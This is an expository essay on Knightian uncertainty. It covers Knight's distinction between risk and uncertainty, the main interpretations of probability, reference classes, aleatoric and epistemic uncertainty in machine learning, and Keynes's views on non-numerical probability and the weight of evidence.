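# Knightian uncertainty, risk and the limits of statistical methods

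## Risk, uncertainty and the meanings of probability

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which nobody has a well-founded numerical probability. The idea goes back to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the American economist Frank Knight tried to explain why profits exist. He attributed them to hazards that businesses cannot measure and therefore cannot turn into an ordinary cost. He used the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes and know their probabilities from symmetry or from stable frequencies. Also in 1921, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* that some probabilities have no numerical value. An opposing school, based on the work of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage between the 1920s and the 1950s, treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. Since a person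 can hold a degree of belief about anything, its members conclude that any uncertainty can have a number and that Knight's distinction makes no difference.

Anyone who gives a probability for the result of a die throw, a fire in one of 100,000 insured houses, or a war within twenty years must base it on something.

The probability of each result when throwing a die comes from the die's shape. The six faces are alike, so each has a chance of one in six, and Knight thought it "merely ridiculous" to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find that out. He accepted that someone who suspects a die is loaded can only test it by throwing it, so even this probability depends on a claim about the die.

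Nobody can reason about the house in that way, because nothing in its construction gives a set of equally likely outcomes. The insurer has to count how many similar houses burned in past years and assume that the proportion will hold.

In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of almost the same name, Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty. About such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". A European war offered neither symmetry among outcomes nor a long record of similar cases. The war came two years later, but this does not test his claim, since one event is compatible with any probability above zero.

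### Four meanings of probability

Whether the war has a probability depends partly on what "probability" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the proposed meanings, four of which matter to the dispute over Knight.

The oldest meaning of probability is the ratio of favourable cases to all equally possible cases, which the mathematicians Abraham de Moivre and Pierre-Simon Laplace championed. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. The difficulty is deciding which cases are equally possible. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about them. If we spread the chances evenly over side length, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. A cube with a half-foot side has a face of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth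 of a cubic foot, so spreading the chances evenly over face area gives 1/4, and over volume 1/8. The cubes are the same in all three cases, and our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer one calculation.

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens, either in an actual group or in an imagined endless series of trials. Insurers and most working statisticians use this meaning. It has an awkward consequence for single events, since even a fair coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, who built the most thorough version of the theory, accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

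Logical probability is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, regardless of what anyone believes. Keynes held a view of this kind. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later tried to calculate such degrees, and a small example shows why a unique number is hard to get. If three objects can each be red or not red, there are eight possible arrangements. If every arrangement has equal weight, seeing one red object leaves the probability that another is red at 1/2, so the observation gives no information about the others. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible total (no red objects, one, two or three). Seeing one red object then raises the probability that another is red to 2/3. He thought his rule simple and natural, but infinitely many other rules also allow learning from observation, and critics doubt that logic alone can choose among them.

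The remaining meaning is a person's degree of belief, or credence, written as a number between 0 and 1. Its defenders usually define it through the bets that the person regards as fair. They require the person's credences to be consistent (a credence of 0.3 in war requires 0.7 in no war) and to be revised by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. De Finetti's version, the most permissive, requires nothing more, so one adviser can put the probability of war at 0.05 and another at 0.6 without either making a mistake in reasoning.

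| Meaning of probability | Throw of a die | Fire in one insured house | War within twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of equally possible cases | 1/6 if the die is fair | None, for want of equal cases | A different number for each way of dividing up the future |
| Long-run frequency | 1/6 over many throws | A rate for the group; for von Mises, nothing for the single house | None, without a class of comparable periods |
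| Logical support | 1/6 on the evidence that the die is fair | Near the group's rate, given the records | Some degree of support, perhaps without a number |
| Degree of belief | 1/6 for almost everyone | Near the group's rate for anyone who knows the records | Any number that fits the person's other beliefs |

The last column explains why the parties so often misunderstand one another. A frequentist who says the war has no probability and a subjectivist who says it has one may agree on every fact about the war. *It's all in your head* (2026), for instance, claims that probabilities always express rational degrees of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. Someone who accepts this can no longer say that only risk has numerical probabilities. Knight's distinction can then survive only as a difference in what the probabilities are based on.

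### State space, expected value and reference class

Every probability belongs to a list of possible outcomes. Decision theorists call this list the state space, and it contains every outcome that a decision takes into account. For one throw of a die it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, require that no probability be negative, that the whole list have probability 1, and that the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up. The axioms supply neither the list nor the starting probabilities, so a person has to choose both and can leave out an outcome even in a simple case. Most people list heads and tails for a coin and forget that it could land on its edge.

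Given a list with probabilities, the expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that 300 of the 100,000 insured houses burn in a typical year and that each fire costs $200,000. The expected loss on one house is

(0.003 × $200,000) + (0.997 × $0) = $600.

Each owner loses either nothing or $200,000, but the insurer's average loss per house will be close to $600. If the fires are independent of one another, the yearly number will fall between about 266 and 334 in nineteen years out of twenty, which puts the cost per house between $532 and $668. Knight explained that insurance converts a contingency into a fixed cost in this way. A wildfire that takes 2,000 houses in an afternoon would wreck the calculation, because those losses are not independent. Keynes had the same arithmetic in mind when he described people acting as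 if they had a list of future advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed". He objected that for the distant future the probabilities are missing.

Even for the houses the number depends on a choice. The reference class is the group of similar cases from which someone takes a frequency in order to apply it to a new case. Suppose that the house in question is built of brick and has a wood stove, and that the insurer's records look like this:

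| Reference class | Houses | Fires in a year | Rate | Expected loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insured houses | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | $600 |
| Brick houses | 80,000 | 160 | 0.2% | $400 |
| Houses with a wood stove | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | $1,600 |
| Brick houses with a wood stove | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% | $1,000 |

The house belongs to all four classes, and every rate is correct. The narrowest class contains the houses most like it, and actuaries subdivide groups for this reason, but narrower classes hold fewer cases. Among 6,000 houses with 30 fires, chance alone will typically move the count by five or six from one year to the next. If the insurer also sorts houses by the age of the wiring, the street and the owner's habits, the class soon shrinks to one house that has never burned, with a rate of zero.

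Knight argued that if the members of a group were exactly alike and in the same circumstances, they would all meet the same fate, and there would be no proportion to measure. A useful frequency therefore needs cases that are similar but not identical, and someone has to judge how similar they must be. An estimate of the probability of war within twenty years depends almost entirely on that judgement. One could count wars in all past twenty-year periods, only in those since 1945, or only among states with nuclear weapons. The answers would differ widely, and some would rest on a handful of cases.

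### Ambiguity and unknown possibilities

Knight set two conditions for treating a venture as a calculable risk. The decision maker must know all the alternative possibilities and be able to determine the probability of each accurately. Either condition can fail without the other, and many writers use "uncertainty" for both failures.

Ambiguity means knowing the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Knight's example is an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) gives a more elaborate example, in which a player faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with a different probability distribution. The player knows how roulette works but not which wheel is in play.

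Unknown possibilities are relevant outcomes missing from the list a person or system is working with. Fauriat (2026), *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, gives the example of the financial models in use before the 2008 crash. These models left out the possibility that mortgage pools in distant regions would fail together, rather than giving it a small or vague probability. Fauriat, who discloses that a language model wrote the paper's prose, concludes more generally that whatever an analyst leaves out of a model does not widen its error bars.

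"Knightian uncertainty" now refers to both ambiguity and unknown possibilities. Cuzzolin equates it with second-order uncertainty, or ambiguity about the probabilities themselves. Fauriat groups it with doubts about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories, which is much closer to unknown possibilities. The difference matters in practice. Someone who does not know the mix of red and black balls in an urn can replace the single probability of drawing red with a range, say from 0.2 to 0.8, and decide cautiously. But that range gives no protection if the urn also holds something unforeseen.

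### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The terms come from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The two categories resemble risk and Knightian uncertainty but do not match them.

A common scheme measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain result has zero. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which model was true, and epistemic uncertainty as the rest. A learner who knows that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2, and this one bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. A learner who knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with probability 1/2 for each, also predicts heads with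 probability 1/2. But the result would be certain if the learner knew which coin it was, so the whole bit is epistemic.

This separation is useful, but every step uses ordinary probabilities. The learner needed a probability of 1/2 for each candidate coin before it could compute anything, and Knight's question is where that 1/2 comes from. An epistemic uncertainty of one bit is therefore still calculated from those probabilities, and it doesn't account for outcomes that appear in none of the candidate models.

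The terms are also not fully settled. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a case with the same structure as the trick coin. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under definitions that measure how much the surviving models disagree, but close to zero under definitions that track how many models survive. In their experiments, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which are supposed to be separate, rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, yet full knowledge of the coin's physical state would allow a better prediction, so the label depends on the model used to analyze the toss.

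Textbooks also define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces, and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that it does not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data of the same kind can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. In the proof, a hidden fact with two equally likely values determines the answer but leaves no trace in the kind of data the learner collects. Any amount of that data leaves the uncertainty at one bit, while a single observation of another kind removes it. Uncertainty about a neighbouring state's secret decision to attack may be similar, since another century of trade statistics might not reduce it but one intercepted order could resolve it.

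### The two questions in dispute

In 2010, MIT News explained Knight's distinction using airlines. An airline may know that it will have one accident in 20 million takeoffs, but the outlook for airlines thirty years ahead involves too many unknown factors to calculate. The article also reported a standard objection that past accident rates may not reflect current conditions either, so strictly speaking only casino games would count as risk and nearly everything else as uncertainty.

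One question is whether risk and uncertainty differ in kind. Some uncertainties may have no well-founded probability, or all may have one, with the probabilities differing only in how much evidence supports them. The other question is whether the distinction limits what statistical methods can do. The insurer's method works while next year's houses burn at about last year's rate. Statistical learning, which fits a predictive rule to past examples and applies it to new ones, also needs the future to resemble the past. It is much less clear what such methods can achieve for a one-off event like the war, or for open-ended inquiry, in which the questions, the possible answers or the test of success are not fixed beforehand.

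## Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight came to probability by trying to explain profit. Competition tends to bring the price of a good down to the cost of making it, including wages, interest, rent and ordinary pay for the owner's work. If a bakery earns more than its costs, other people open bakeries, bid up bakers' wages and undercut its prices until the surplus is gone. Yet some businesses do earn a surplus, and others make a loss. Knight called this difference "profit", whether positive or negative, and asked why competition never removes it.

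In *Theories of Profit*, the second chapter of his 1921 book, Knight rejected the two leading American explanations of profit. John Bates Clark attributed profit to change, such as population growth, inventions and new wants. Knight replied that nobody profits from a change everybody foresees. If the whole town knows that a railway will arrive in five years, the price of land rises today. Frederick Hawley thought profit was the reward for taking risks. Knight replied that a business can get rid of a risk of known size by insuring against it or pooling many cases, and that an owner who could do this cheaply and refuses is simply gambling.

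Knight's reply to Hawley doesn't hold for losses that are not independent, such as those from a wildfire. Even if economists knew the exact chance of a national slump, no pool of firms could absorb the losses, and investors might well demand extra pay for bearing the risk. The argument does work for independent losses, and Knight illustrated it with champagne.

### Bursting bottles

The example came from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, and nobody can tell which ones will. Knight gave no figures, but suppose that a producer spends $1,000,000 on filling 100,000 bottles and that 5% burst every year. The 95,000 surviving bottles have to cover the whole outlay:

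$1,000,000 / 95,000 = $10.53 per bottle.

If the bottles burst independently, the producer will lose between about 4,860 and 5,140 of them in nineteen years out of twenty, so the cost per bottle will stay between $10.51 and $10.54. Competitors have the same cost, and the price settles close to it. A burst rate of 20% would raise the price to $12.50, but producers would still break even. The loss is a fixed cost, like glass or labour, and customers pay for it.

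A grower with only 20 bottles is less safe. On average one will burst, but there is a 36% chance that none will and an 8% chance that three or more will. Growers in this position can share their losses through insurance.

Suppose one producer switches to an untried glass, which cuts the outlay to $900,000, while everyone else keeps the old glass and the price stays at $10.53. Nobody knows how often the new bottles burst. If 2% burst, the producer sells 98,000 bottles and makes about $132,000. If 30% burst, the producer sells 70,000 and loses about $163,000. If all producers had known the rate would be 2%, they would all have switched, and competition would have pushed the price down to $9.18, leaving no profit. The producer who guessed right earns the $132,000 because competitors were unsure of the rate.

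Knight generalized this into a theory of the entrepreneur, the person who hires labour and equipment at rates agreed in advance and keeps whatever remains after selling the product. That remainder depends on how far the entrepreneur's judgement differs from other people's, and on who turns out to be right. If entrepreneurs as a group are too optimistic, they bid wages and rents up so far that together they lose money.

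### Sorting cases into groups

The burst rate was known for the old glass but not for the new. In chapter VII of his book, Knight used this kind of difference to classify probabilities by how people arrive at them.

*A priori* probability comes from reasoning alone, as with a die. The cases are identical except for factors that are really undetermined. Knight thought business almost never offers such cases.

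Statistical probability comes from records, as with the champagne bottles or the insured houses. But anyone who expects last year's rate to hold next year must also judge that unmeasured causes will not all push it in the same direction.

Knight's third kind of probability is the estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". He called the *a priori* and statistical kinds "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for estimates. Knight knew that people also put numbers on estimates. He distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether a case belongs to a group of cases similar enough that the frequency of an outcome in the group is evidence about that case.

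His main example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can easily find out the builder's price, the output of the new machines and this year's orders, but will find it much harder to learn what customers will want in five years or whether a competitor is secretly building too. The manufacturer weighs these things and concludes that the extension will be profitable. Knight asked for the probability that this conclusion is wrong. Nobody can calculate it *a priori*, because a factory's possible futures, unlike the faces of a die, are not equally likely. He thought nobody could find it by counting similar cases either, because too few decisions resemble this one.

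A manufacturer deciding whether to extend a factory could still count past cases. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 recorded extensions made money. These records include breweries and shipyards, good years and bad, well-run firms and chaotic ones. A narrower class holds fewer cases, and perhaps only four firms match the manufacturer's in trade, size and competitors. Knight admitted that nothing is absolutely unique and that anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough likeness. But he found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on a figure like 60%, or on the even chances that pure ignorance would suggest. He thought the manufacturer would give far more weight to their opinion of their own judgement.

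Manufacturers may behave this way, but it may not be sensible. In the next chapter Knight wrote that the typical person has an "inveterate belief" in their own luck, especially when the outcome depends on their own judgement. A manufacturer with that belief might do better relying on the crude 60%. Knight showed that the figure is weak evidence about this factory, but not that the manufacturer's confidence is stronger evidence.

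### The estimate of an estimate

Knight thought that the manufacturer makes two separate judgements, an estimate of what the extension will bring in and an estimate of how far to trust that figure. The economist Irving Fisher held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Knight replied that a person's action depends on their confidence in an opinion as much as on how favourable the opinion is. He called the probability attached to such a judgement "an estimate of an estimate".

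The judgement that a person starts with may itself be a probability. Suppose that the manufacturer puts the chance of success at 60%, and thinks that there is a 70% chance that this figure is sound. Knight suggested in passing that the overall degree of uncertainty is the product of the two, which would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That product leaves something out, since it counts the extension as a certain failure whenever the 60% is unsound. If an unsound estimate would still leave a 30% chance of success, the total is

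(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.51.

The calculation merges the two judgements into one number, and a subjectivist would say that the manufacturer needs no other. But suppose another manufacturer has spent a year interviewing customers and also arrives at 51%. Although both give the same probability, the first manufacturer has much more to gain from delaying or paying for a survey, because its estimate is shakier.

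Jochen Runde, a Cambridge economist who has written on both Knight and Keynes, regards this as a neglected part of the book. In an interview with Singh (2024), *Jochen Runde On Uncertainty, Probability, And Heuristics*, he said that modern decision theory infers people's probabilities from their choices between gambles, and so does not distinguish how strongly they believe something from how confident they are in that belief.

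### Two men and an urn

Knight used an urn of red and black balls to ask whether a probability is a fact about the world or about what somebody knows. One man knows only that the urn holds balls of both colours, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. For the second man, the probability of drawing red is 75%. For the first it seems to be 50%, unless we say that it is "really" 75% and he doesn't know it.

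Knight admitted that if the ignorant man has to bet, he must act as if the chances were equal. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the ball is black. He would value the ticket at 50 cents, while the man who knows the mix would value it at 25 cents. If the ignorant man buys 100 such tickets at 50 cents each, with the ball replaced after every draw, he should expect to lose about $25 to a seller who knows the mix. The seller gains from the buyer's error, much as the champagne producer gained from competitors' doubts.

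Even so, Knight refused to treat the two men's probabilities as the same kind. In his view, we know that there is no reason to expect heads from a fair coin, rather than simply lacking one. He argued that only real indifference among the causes could explain why long runs of coin tosses match the calculated odds. The first man's even chances rest on ignorance and would fail such a test, since about 300 of 400 balls drawn with replacement would be red.

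He then described a case in which someone may look into the urn but may not count the balls. This person can estimate the mix, and so knows more than the ignorant man but less than someone who has counted. The same urn can thus give rise to every kind of judgement in Knight's scheme. Counting the balls gives an *a priori* probability, recording many draws gives a statistical one, and a glance gives an estimate. Runde (2021), in *Probability, risk and uncertainty*, notes that Daniel Ellsberg later used versions of this urn in his work on how people choose between known and unknown chances.

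Knight conceded, though his followers often leave this out, that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person acts in a single case. Someone who bets once without knowing the odds behaves like someone who knows that the chances are even. For Knight, the distinction matters because measurable cases can be grouped, and grouping turns them into costs.

### Shades of similarity and a person's record

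Knight repeatedly admitted that the three kinds have no sharp boundaries between them. He thought that no real group of cases is perfectly uniform and that almost every case resembles some others. He argued that even calling an event possible implies that "such things" have happened before, and those earlier events already form a rough class.

Knight's survey of the insurance business of his day covers this whole range. Life insurance came closest to a game of chance, because insurers could match healthy people by age, sex, occupation and habits. Fire insurers had thousands of classes of building and still had to use judgement in many cases. Sickness and accident insurers could not classify claims objectively, and their policies cost far more than they should have. At the far end, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or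 guarantee the weather in places without weather records. Knight described the pricing of such policies as close to guesswork.

Knight observed that when underwriters were competent and cautious, the premiums for even the oddest contingencies covered the losses, although they were based on guesswork. A coronation has little in common with a rainy fête, but the same people had judged both, and their errors tended to cancel out. Their exercise of judgement made these unlike events a group.

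Knight also applied this idea to individuals. We can hardly group a manufacturer's decision with those of other manufacturers, but we can group it with the manufacturer's own earlier decisions, however varied they were. Someone who has been right in 30 of 40 major decisions has a success rate of 75%, which is some evidence about their next decision even if it is unlike all the others. Knight thought that an astonishing number of real decisions rest on this kind of reasoning, although people rarely calculate the rate. Using a person's past decisions as a reference class lets us treat some estimates as statistical probabilities, and modern forecasters score their own records in the same way.

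Such a class has limits. If a manager succeeds in 30 of 40 decisions, that 75% rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 61% to 88%. A second manager who succeeds in 24 of 40 looks worse, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one in five pairs of equally able managers. Knight wrote that only a considerable number of trials gives a dependable estimate of ability, and that a working life is too short to include many large decisions. People are also better at judging some matters than others, so a record in buying wheat is weak evidence of skill in hiring. The quality of someone's judgements may also fall as they take on more of them.

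Outsiders face a further obstacle, which Knight called moral hazard. An insurance company that covered a manufacturer against bad decisions would weaken the manufacturer's reason to make good ones, and it could not observe the manufacturer's thinking to check. Business owners do not have this problem with their own decisions. Knight thought this was one cause of large firms, since a company that makes hundreds of decisions can offset the losses from bad guesses with the gains from good ones. He gave similar explanations for professional speculators, who enter a market a thousand times for every time a flour miller does, and for promoters, who found many companies and expect most of them to disappoint.

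Knight's uncertainty is mostly uncertainty about people's judgement. If everyone knew exactly how good each person's judgement was, competing employers would pay for that skill as they pay for any other, and the reward would be a wage. Knight concluded that true profit can exist only if people cannot measure the worth of a judgement or nobody has pooled enough judgements to even out the errors.

### What Knight meant by uncertainty

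Economists still disagree about how to read Knight. The most common reading is that uncertain events have no probabilities. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, identify Milton Friedman's 1976 textbook as the standard source for this reading, and observe that the reading made Knight easy to dismiss for anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

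Knight denied that a manufacturer's probability estimate has an objective basis, but he granted that the manufacturer makes one. The common reading includes only the first point. Knight wrote that an objectively measurable probability is "simply inapplicable" to business decisions, but he also wrote of the manufacturer that "a judgment of probability is actually made in such cases". He proposed the terms "objective" and "subjective" probability for risk and uncertainty respectively. He had therefore already accepted the subjectivist reply that people can always state their odds.

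LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they have subjective probabilities. In their account, he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen through moral hazard, or through adverse selection, where people who know they are bad risks are the keenest to buy cover. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* attributes an older version of the insurance interpretation to the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

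The economists John Kay and Mervyn King dispute the claim about subjective probabilities in SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, arguing that Knight and Keynes denied it and that rational people do not bet on most things. Knight's writing partly supports both sides. He described people's reactions to uncertainty as erratic and full of superstition, which is hard to reconcile with consistent odds, but he then set this aside and assumed rational conduct because he saw no other way to analyse behaviour.

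One passage strongly supports the insurance reading. In it, Knight said that uniqueness alone does not explain why nobody insures business decisions, and he gave moral hazard as a further cause. But he described such a risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", which makes the lack of insurance a consequence of uncertainty. In *Theories of Profit* he also considered a risk that people can measure but cannot insure because of moral hazard. He argued that businesses would find another way to pool it and that it would yield no profit, so it remains a risk in his sense. With the coronation policy, by contrast, Lloyd's insured something that it could barely measure.

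A milder version of LeRoy and Singell's view fits better. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that LeRoy and Singell define uncertainty as the absence of an objective, or publicly verifiable, probability distribution. An insurer and a manufacturer can agree on a premium for fire because both can inspect the fire records, but they have no such records for the manufacturer's judgement. This distinction is close to what Knight wrote about instances that outsiders cannot describe or control.

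Langlois and Cosgel think the problem begins with listing the possible outcomes, before anyone assigns probabilities. An insurer and a householder agree on what "house burns down" means, so they can write a contract about it. In the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know more than buyers about which cars are bad, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel argue that under Knight's uncertainty people do not share such categories. The entrepreneur must first make a qualitative judgement, imagining what might happen, and only then can attach probabilities, which is how they interpret the "estimate of an estimate". This would explain why firms exist, since nobody can write a contract about events that the parties have not yet thought of.

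Their best evidence is Knight's condition that a venture counts as calculable only if a person knows all the alternative possibilities. The phrase they rely on most, about having no basis for "classifying instances", is weaker support, because Knight's instances are usually cases, such as houses or decisions. He distinguished them from outcomes when he wrote of "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances". The manufacturer can easily list the outcomes as amounts of money gained or lost, but he lacks a set of similar factories. Knight also generally described a person in a business venture as expecting a result within certain limits and thinking other amounts less likely the further they lie outside those limits.

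Runde told Singh that he had found no passage in which Knight explicitly extends uncertainty to outcomes that nobody has imagined. One sentence in chapter VIII comes close. After listing the ways in which people differ in dealing with uncertainty, Knight added that "for completeness" one should perhaps include occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, but he did not develop the thought. Langlois and Cosgel have a good theory of entrepreneurship, and Knight's book contains the beginnings of it, but most of Knight's argument concerns situations that have no comparable cases.

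Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, finds "an elementary confusion" in Knight's formulation, a criticism that applies whichever reading is correct. As Runde explained to Singh, Knight seems to place dice, fire statistics and business estimates on one continuous scale of decreasing precision. But an *a priori* probability follows from assuming that all possible outcomes are equally likely, and a statistical one follows from tabulating what happened. An insurer who sorts houses ever more finely improves the classes but never arrives at a set of equally likely outcomes like the faces of a die.

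Knight invited the criticism by saying that the practical difference between dice and fire risks seems to depend on how accurately we classify the cases, which puts them on one scale. But elsewhere he called the two "logically different types of inference", and when he wrote of gradations he named life and fire hazards as one extreme and a unique act of judgement as the other. Runde allows that Knight may not have intended a single continuum. Without the dice, the scale still holds, running from well-sorted fire risks through doubtful Lloyd's policies to the factory extension. Knight himself said that statistics and estimates on that scale differ by degree. His survey of insurance supports this much better than it supports his demand, a few pages earlier, that we "radically" distinguish an estimate's liability to error from probability of either type.

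## Keynes on probabilities without numbers and the weight of evidence

While Knight asked whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases, Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, asked how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Most evidence does not prove its conclusion, but Keynes held that a logical relation still connects the two and makes a certain degree of belief in the conclusion rational. He called this relation probability, and wrote a/h for the probability of the conclusion a on the evidence h.

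On this view a conclusion is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a town is three miles away only from some starting point. The philosopher C. D. Broad, reviewing the book in *Critical Notices* (1922), gave the example of a man who has just swallowed arsenic. On that evidence he will probably be dead within half an hour. If we learn that he has also taken an emetic, the probability of his death falls, but the earlier probability was still correct for the earlier evidence, even if the man lives.

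Knight had puzzled over two men, only one of whom knew that an urn held three red balls for every black one. For Keynes, each man's probability is relative to what he knows, so neither is the real one. But neither man may choose his own figure, because the evidence alone determines how probable the conclusion is, a claim that subjectivists reject.

### Probabilities that have no number

Many earlier writers assumed that every probability is a number, even if nobody can find it. Keynes examined insurance brokers, who seemed to put numbers on everything. In August 1912, Lloyd's charged 60% of the sum insured for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30% for William Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. The rates add up to 110%, so a broker who sold £100 of cover on each candidate would collect £110 and pay out £100, whichever of the three won. Knight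 noticed that premiums for unusual events covered the losses, and Keynes's example shows that a broker can achieve this without knowing any of the probabilities.

He also discussed an English court case. A newspaper received 6,000 photographs for a beauty contest, its readers voted 50 women into the final, and an arbiter was to choose 12 winners. One finalist sued because the organisers had not given her a fair opportunity to attend. An appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But she had topped the vote in her district, which improved her chance by an unknown amount, and nobody could measure the arbiter's taste. Keynes thought the judge could reach a number only by ignoring some of the evidence.

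Keynes went further and denied that we can always say which of two probabilities is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black when we set out for a walk, he thought that rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that we may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

His rule for comparing probabilities shows why. One new piece of relevant evidence always raises or lowers a probability, but two pieces that pull in opposite directions may have no definite joint effect. The rule partly ranks the probability of rain on four sets of evidence:

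| What we know besides the season | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| Black clouds | Highest |
| Nothing more | Between the highest and the lowest |
| Black clouds and a high barometer | Between the highest and the lowest |
| High barometer | Lowest |

Adding a high barometer to black clouds lowers the probability of rain, and adding black clouds to a high barometer raises it, so the probability given both signs lies between the probabilities given each alone. The probability given only the season also lies between them, but nothing ranks it against the probability given both signs. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order. The two middle probabilities are not equal either. If they were, adding one more slight sign of rain to the clouds and barometer would make rain more probable than it is given the season alone, and most people would still hesitate to say that.

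Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book in blue morocco leather resembles one in red morocco, and so does a book in red calf, but there may be no answer to which of the two resembles it more. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, quotes Keynes's remark that many probabilities without numbers "can be placed nevertheless between numerical limits". Modern theories of imprecise credence develop this idea.

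The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, then eighteen, disagreed in *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922). He argued that a probability may have a number even if our logical insight is too poor to find it. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who reached a mountain hidden in mist and "assigned it a non-numerical height because he could not see" whether it was taller than the others.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues only that the number is hard to find. But surveyors know what measuring a mountain would involve, while Keynes complained that nobody had suggested any method, however impractical, for measuring every probability. One could record how often it rains on days with black clouds and a high barometer, but that record would be new evidence and so would give a new probability, rather than reveal a number that the old evidence already contained.

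### Equal ignorance

Keynes thought that a probability has a number only if we can divide the possibilities into equally probable alternatives. The usual rule for finding them is to treat alternatives as equally probable when we know of no reason to prefer one, which he named the principle of indifference. We saw one way this rule fails in the earlier example of the cubes with unknown sides.

In a simpler example, the principle of indifference fails when we merely rename the alternatives. Suppose a man lives in Great Britain, Ireland or France, and we know nothing about the size or population of these places. The principle gives each a probability of 1/3. If we call Great Britain and Ireland "the British Isles", there are two alternatives, and the probability that he lives in France rises to 1/2, although our knowledge of the man has not changed.

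To repair the principle of indifference, Keynes required the relevant evidence to have the same form for each alternative. He also ruled out any alternative that can be split into smaller ones of the same kind. The British Isles can be split into Great Britain and Ireland, so they cannot count as a single alternative alongside France. A continuous quantity can always be split further, so he proposed dividing its range into segments of a fixed length and using those as the alternatives.

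Ramsey found that this repair does not remove the contradiction. Suppose that a substance has a density between 1 and 3. Dividing this range into two equal segments gives a probability of 1/2 that the density is between 1 and 2. The volume of one unit of mass is 1 divided by the density, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. Dividing the range of volumes equally at 2/3, which corresponds to a density of 1.5, gives a probability of 1/2 that the density is between 1 and 1.5. Together, the two results leave zero probability that it is between 1.5 and 2. Ramsey concluded that in such cases there is no probability of any kind.

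The repaired rule does give an answer for an urn of four balls, each black or white. Keynes gave equal probability to the 16 possible arrangements rather than to the five possible numbers of black balls. He objected that the numbers are not alike, because six arrangements make two balls black and only four make one ball black. But as in Carnap's example of the three objects, equal weights for the arrangements make past draws useless for predicting the next one, so Keynes needed some other basis for learning from experience.

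### The weight of evidence

The two manufacturers who arrived at 51% had very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". New relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always increases its weight.

Keynes compared two urns. We know that the first holds black and white balls in equal numbers. About the second, we know only that each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both urns, but the figure for the first has more weight.

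Keynes didn't say how many balls the urns hold, but suppose that each holds ten. If we draw repeatedly from the counted urn, putting each ball back, about half of the draws will be white. The uncounted urn has a 34% chance of holding at least seven balls of one colour, so the proportion of white draws may settle far from half.

Keynes warned against treating weight as the chance that a probability is correct. Knight came close to doing this when he attached a probability to the manufacturer's own estimate. For Keynes, 1/2 is the right probability of drawing a white ball from the urn before anyone has counted its contents. If somebody then counts the balls and finds that seven of the ten are white, the probability on that new evidence is 7/10, but 1/2 was still right on the earlier evidence.

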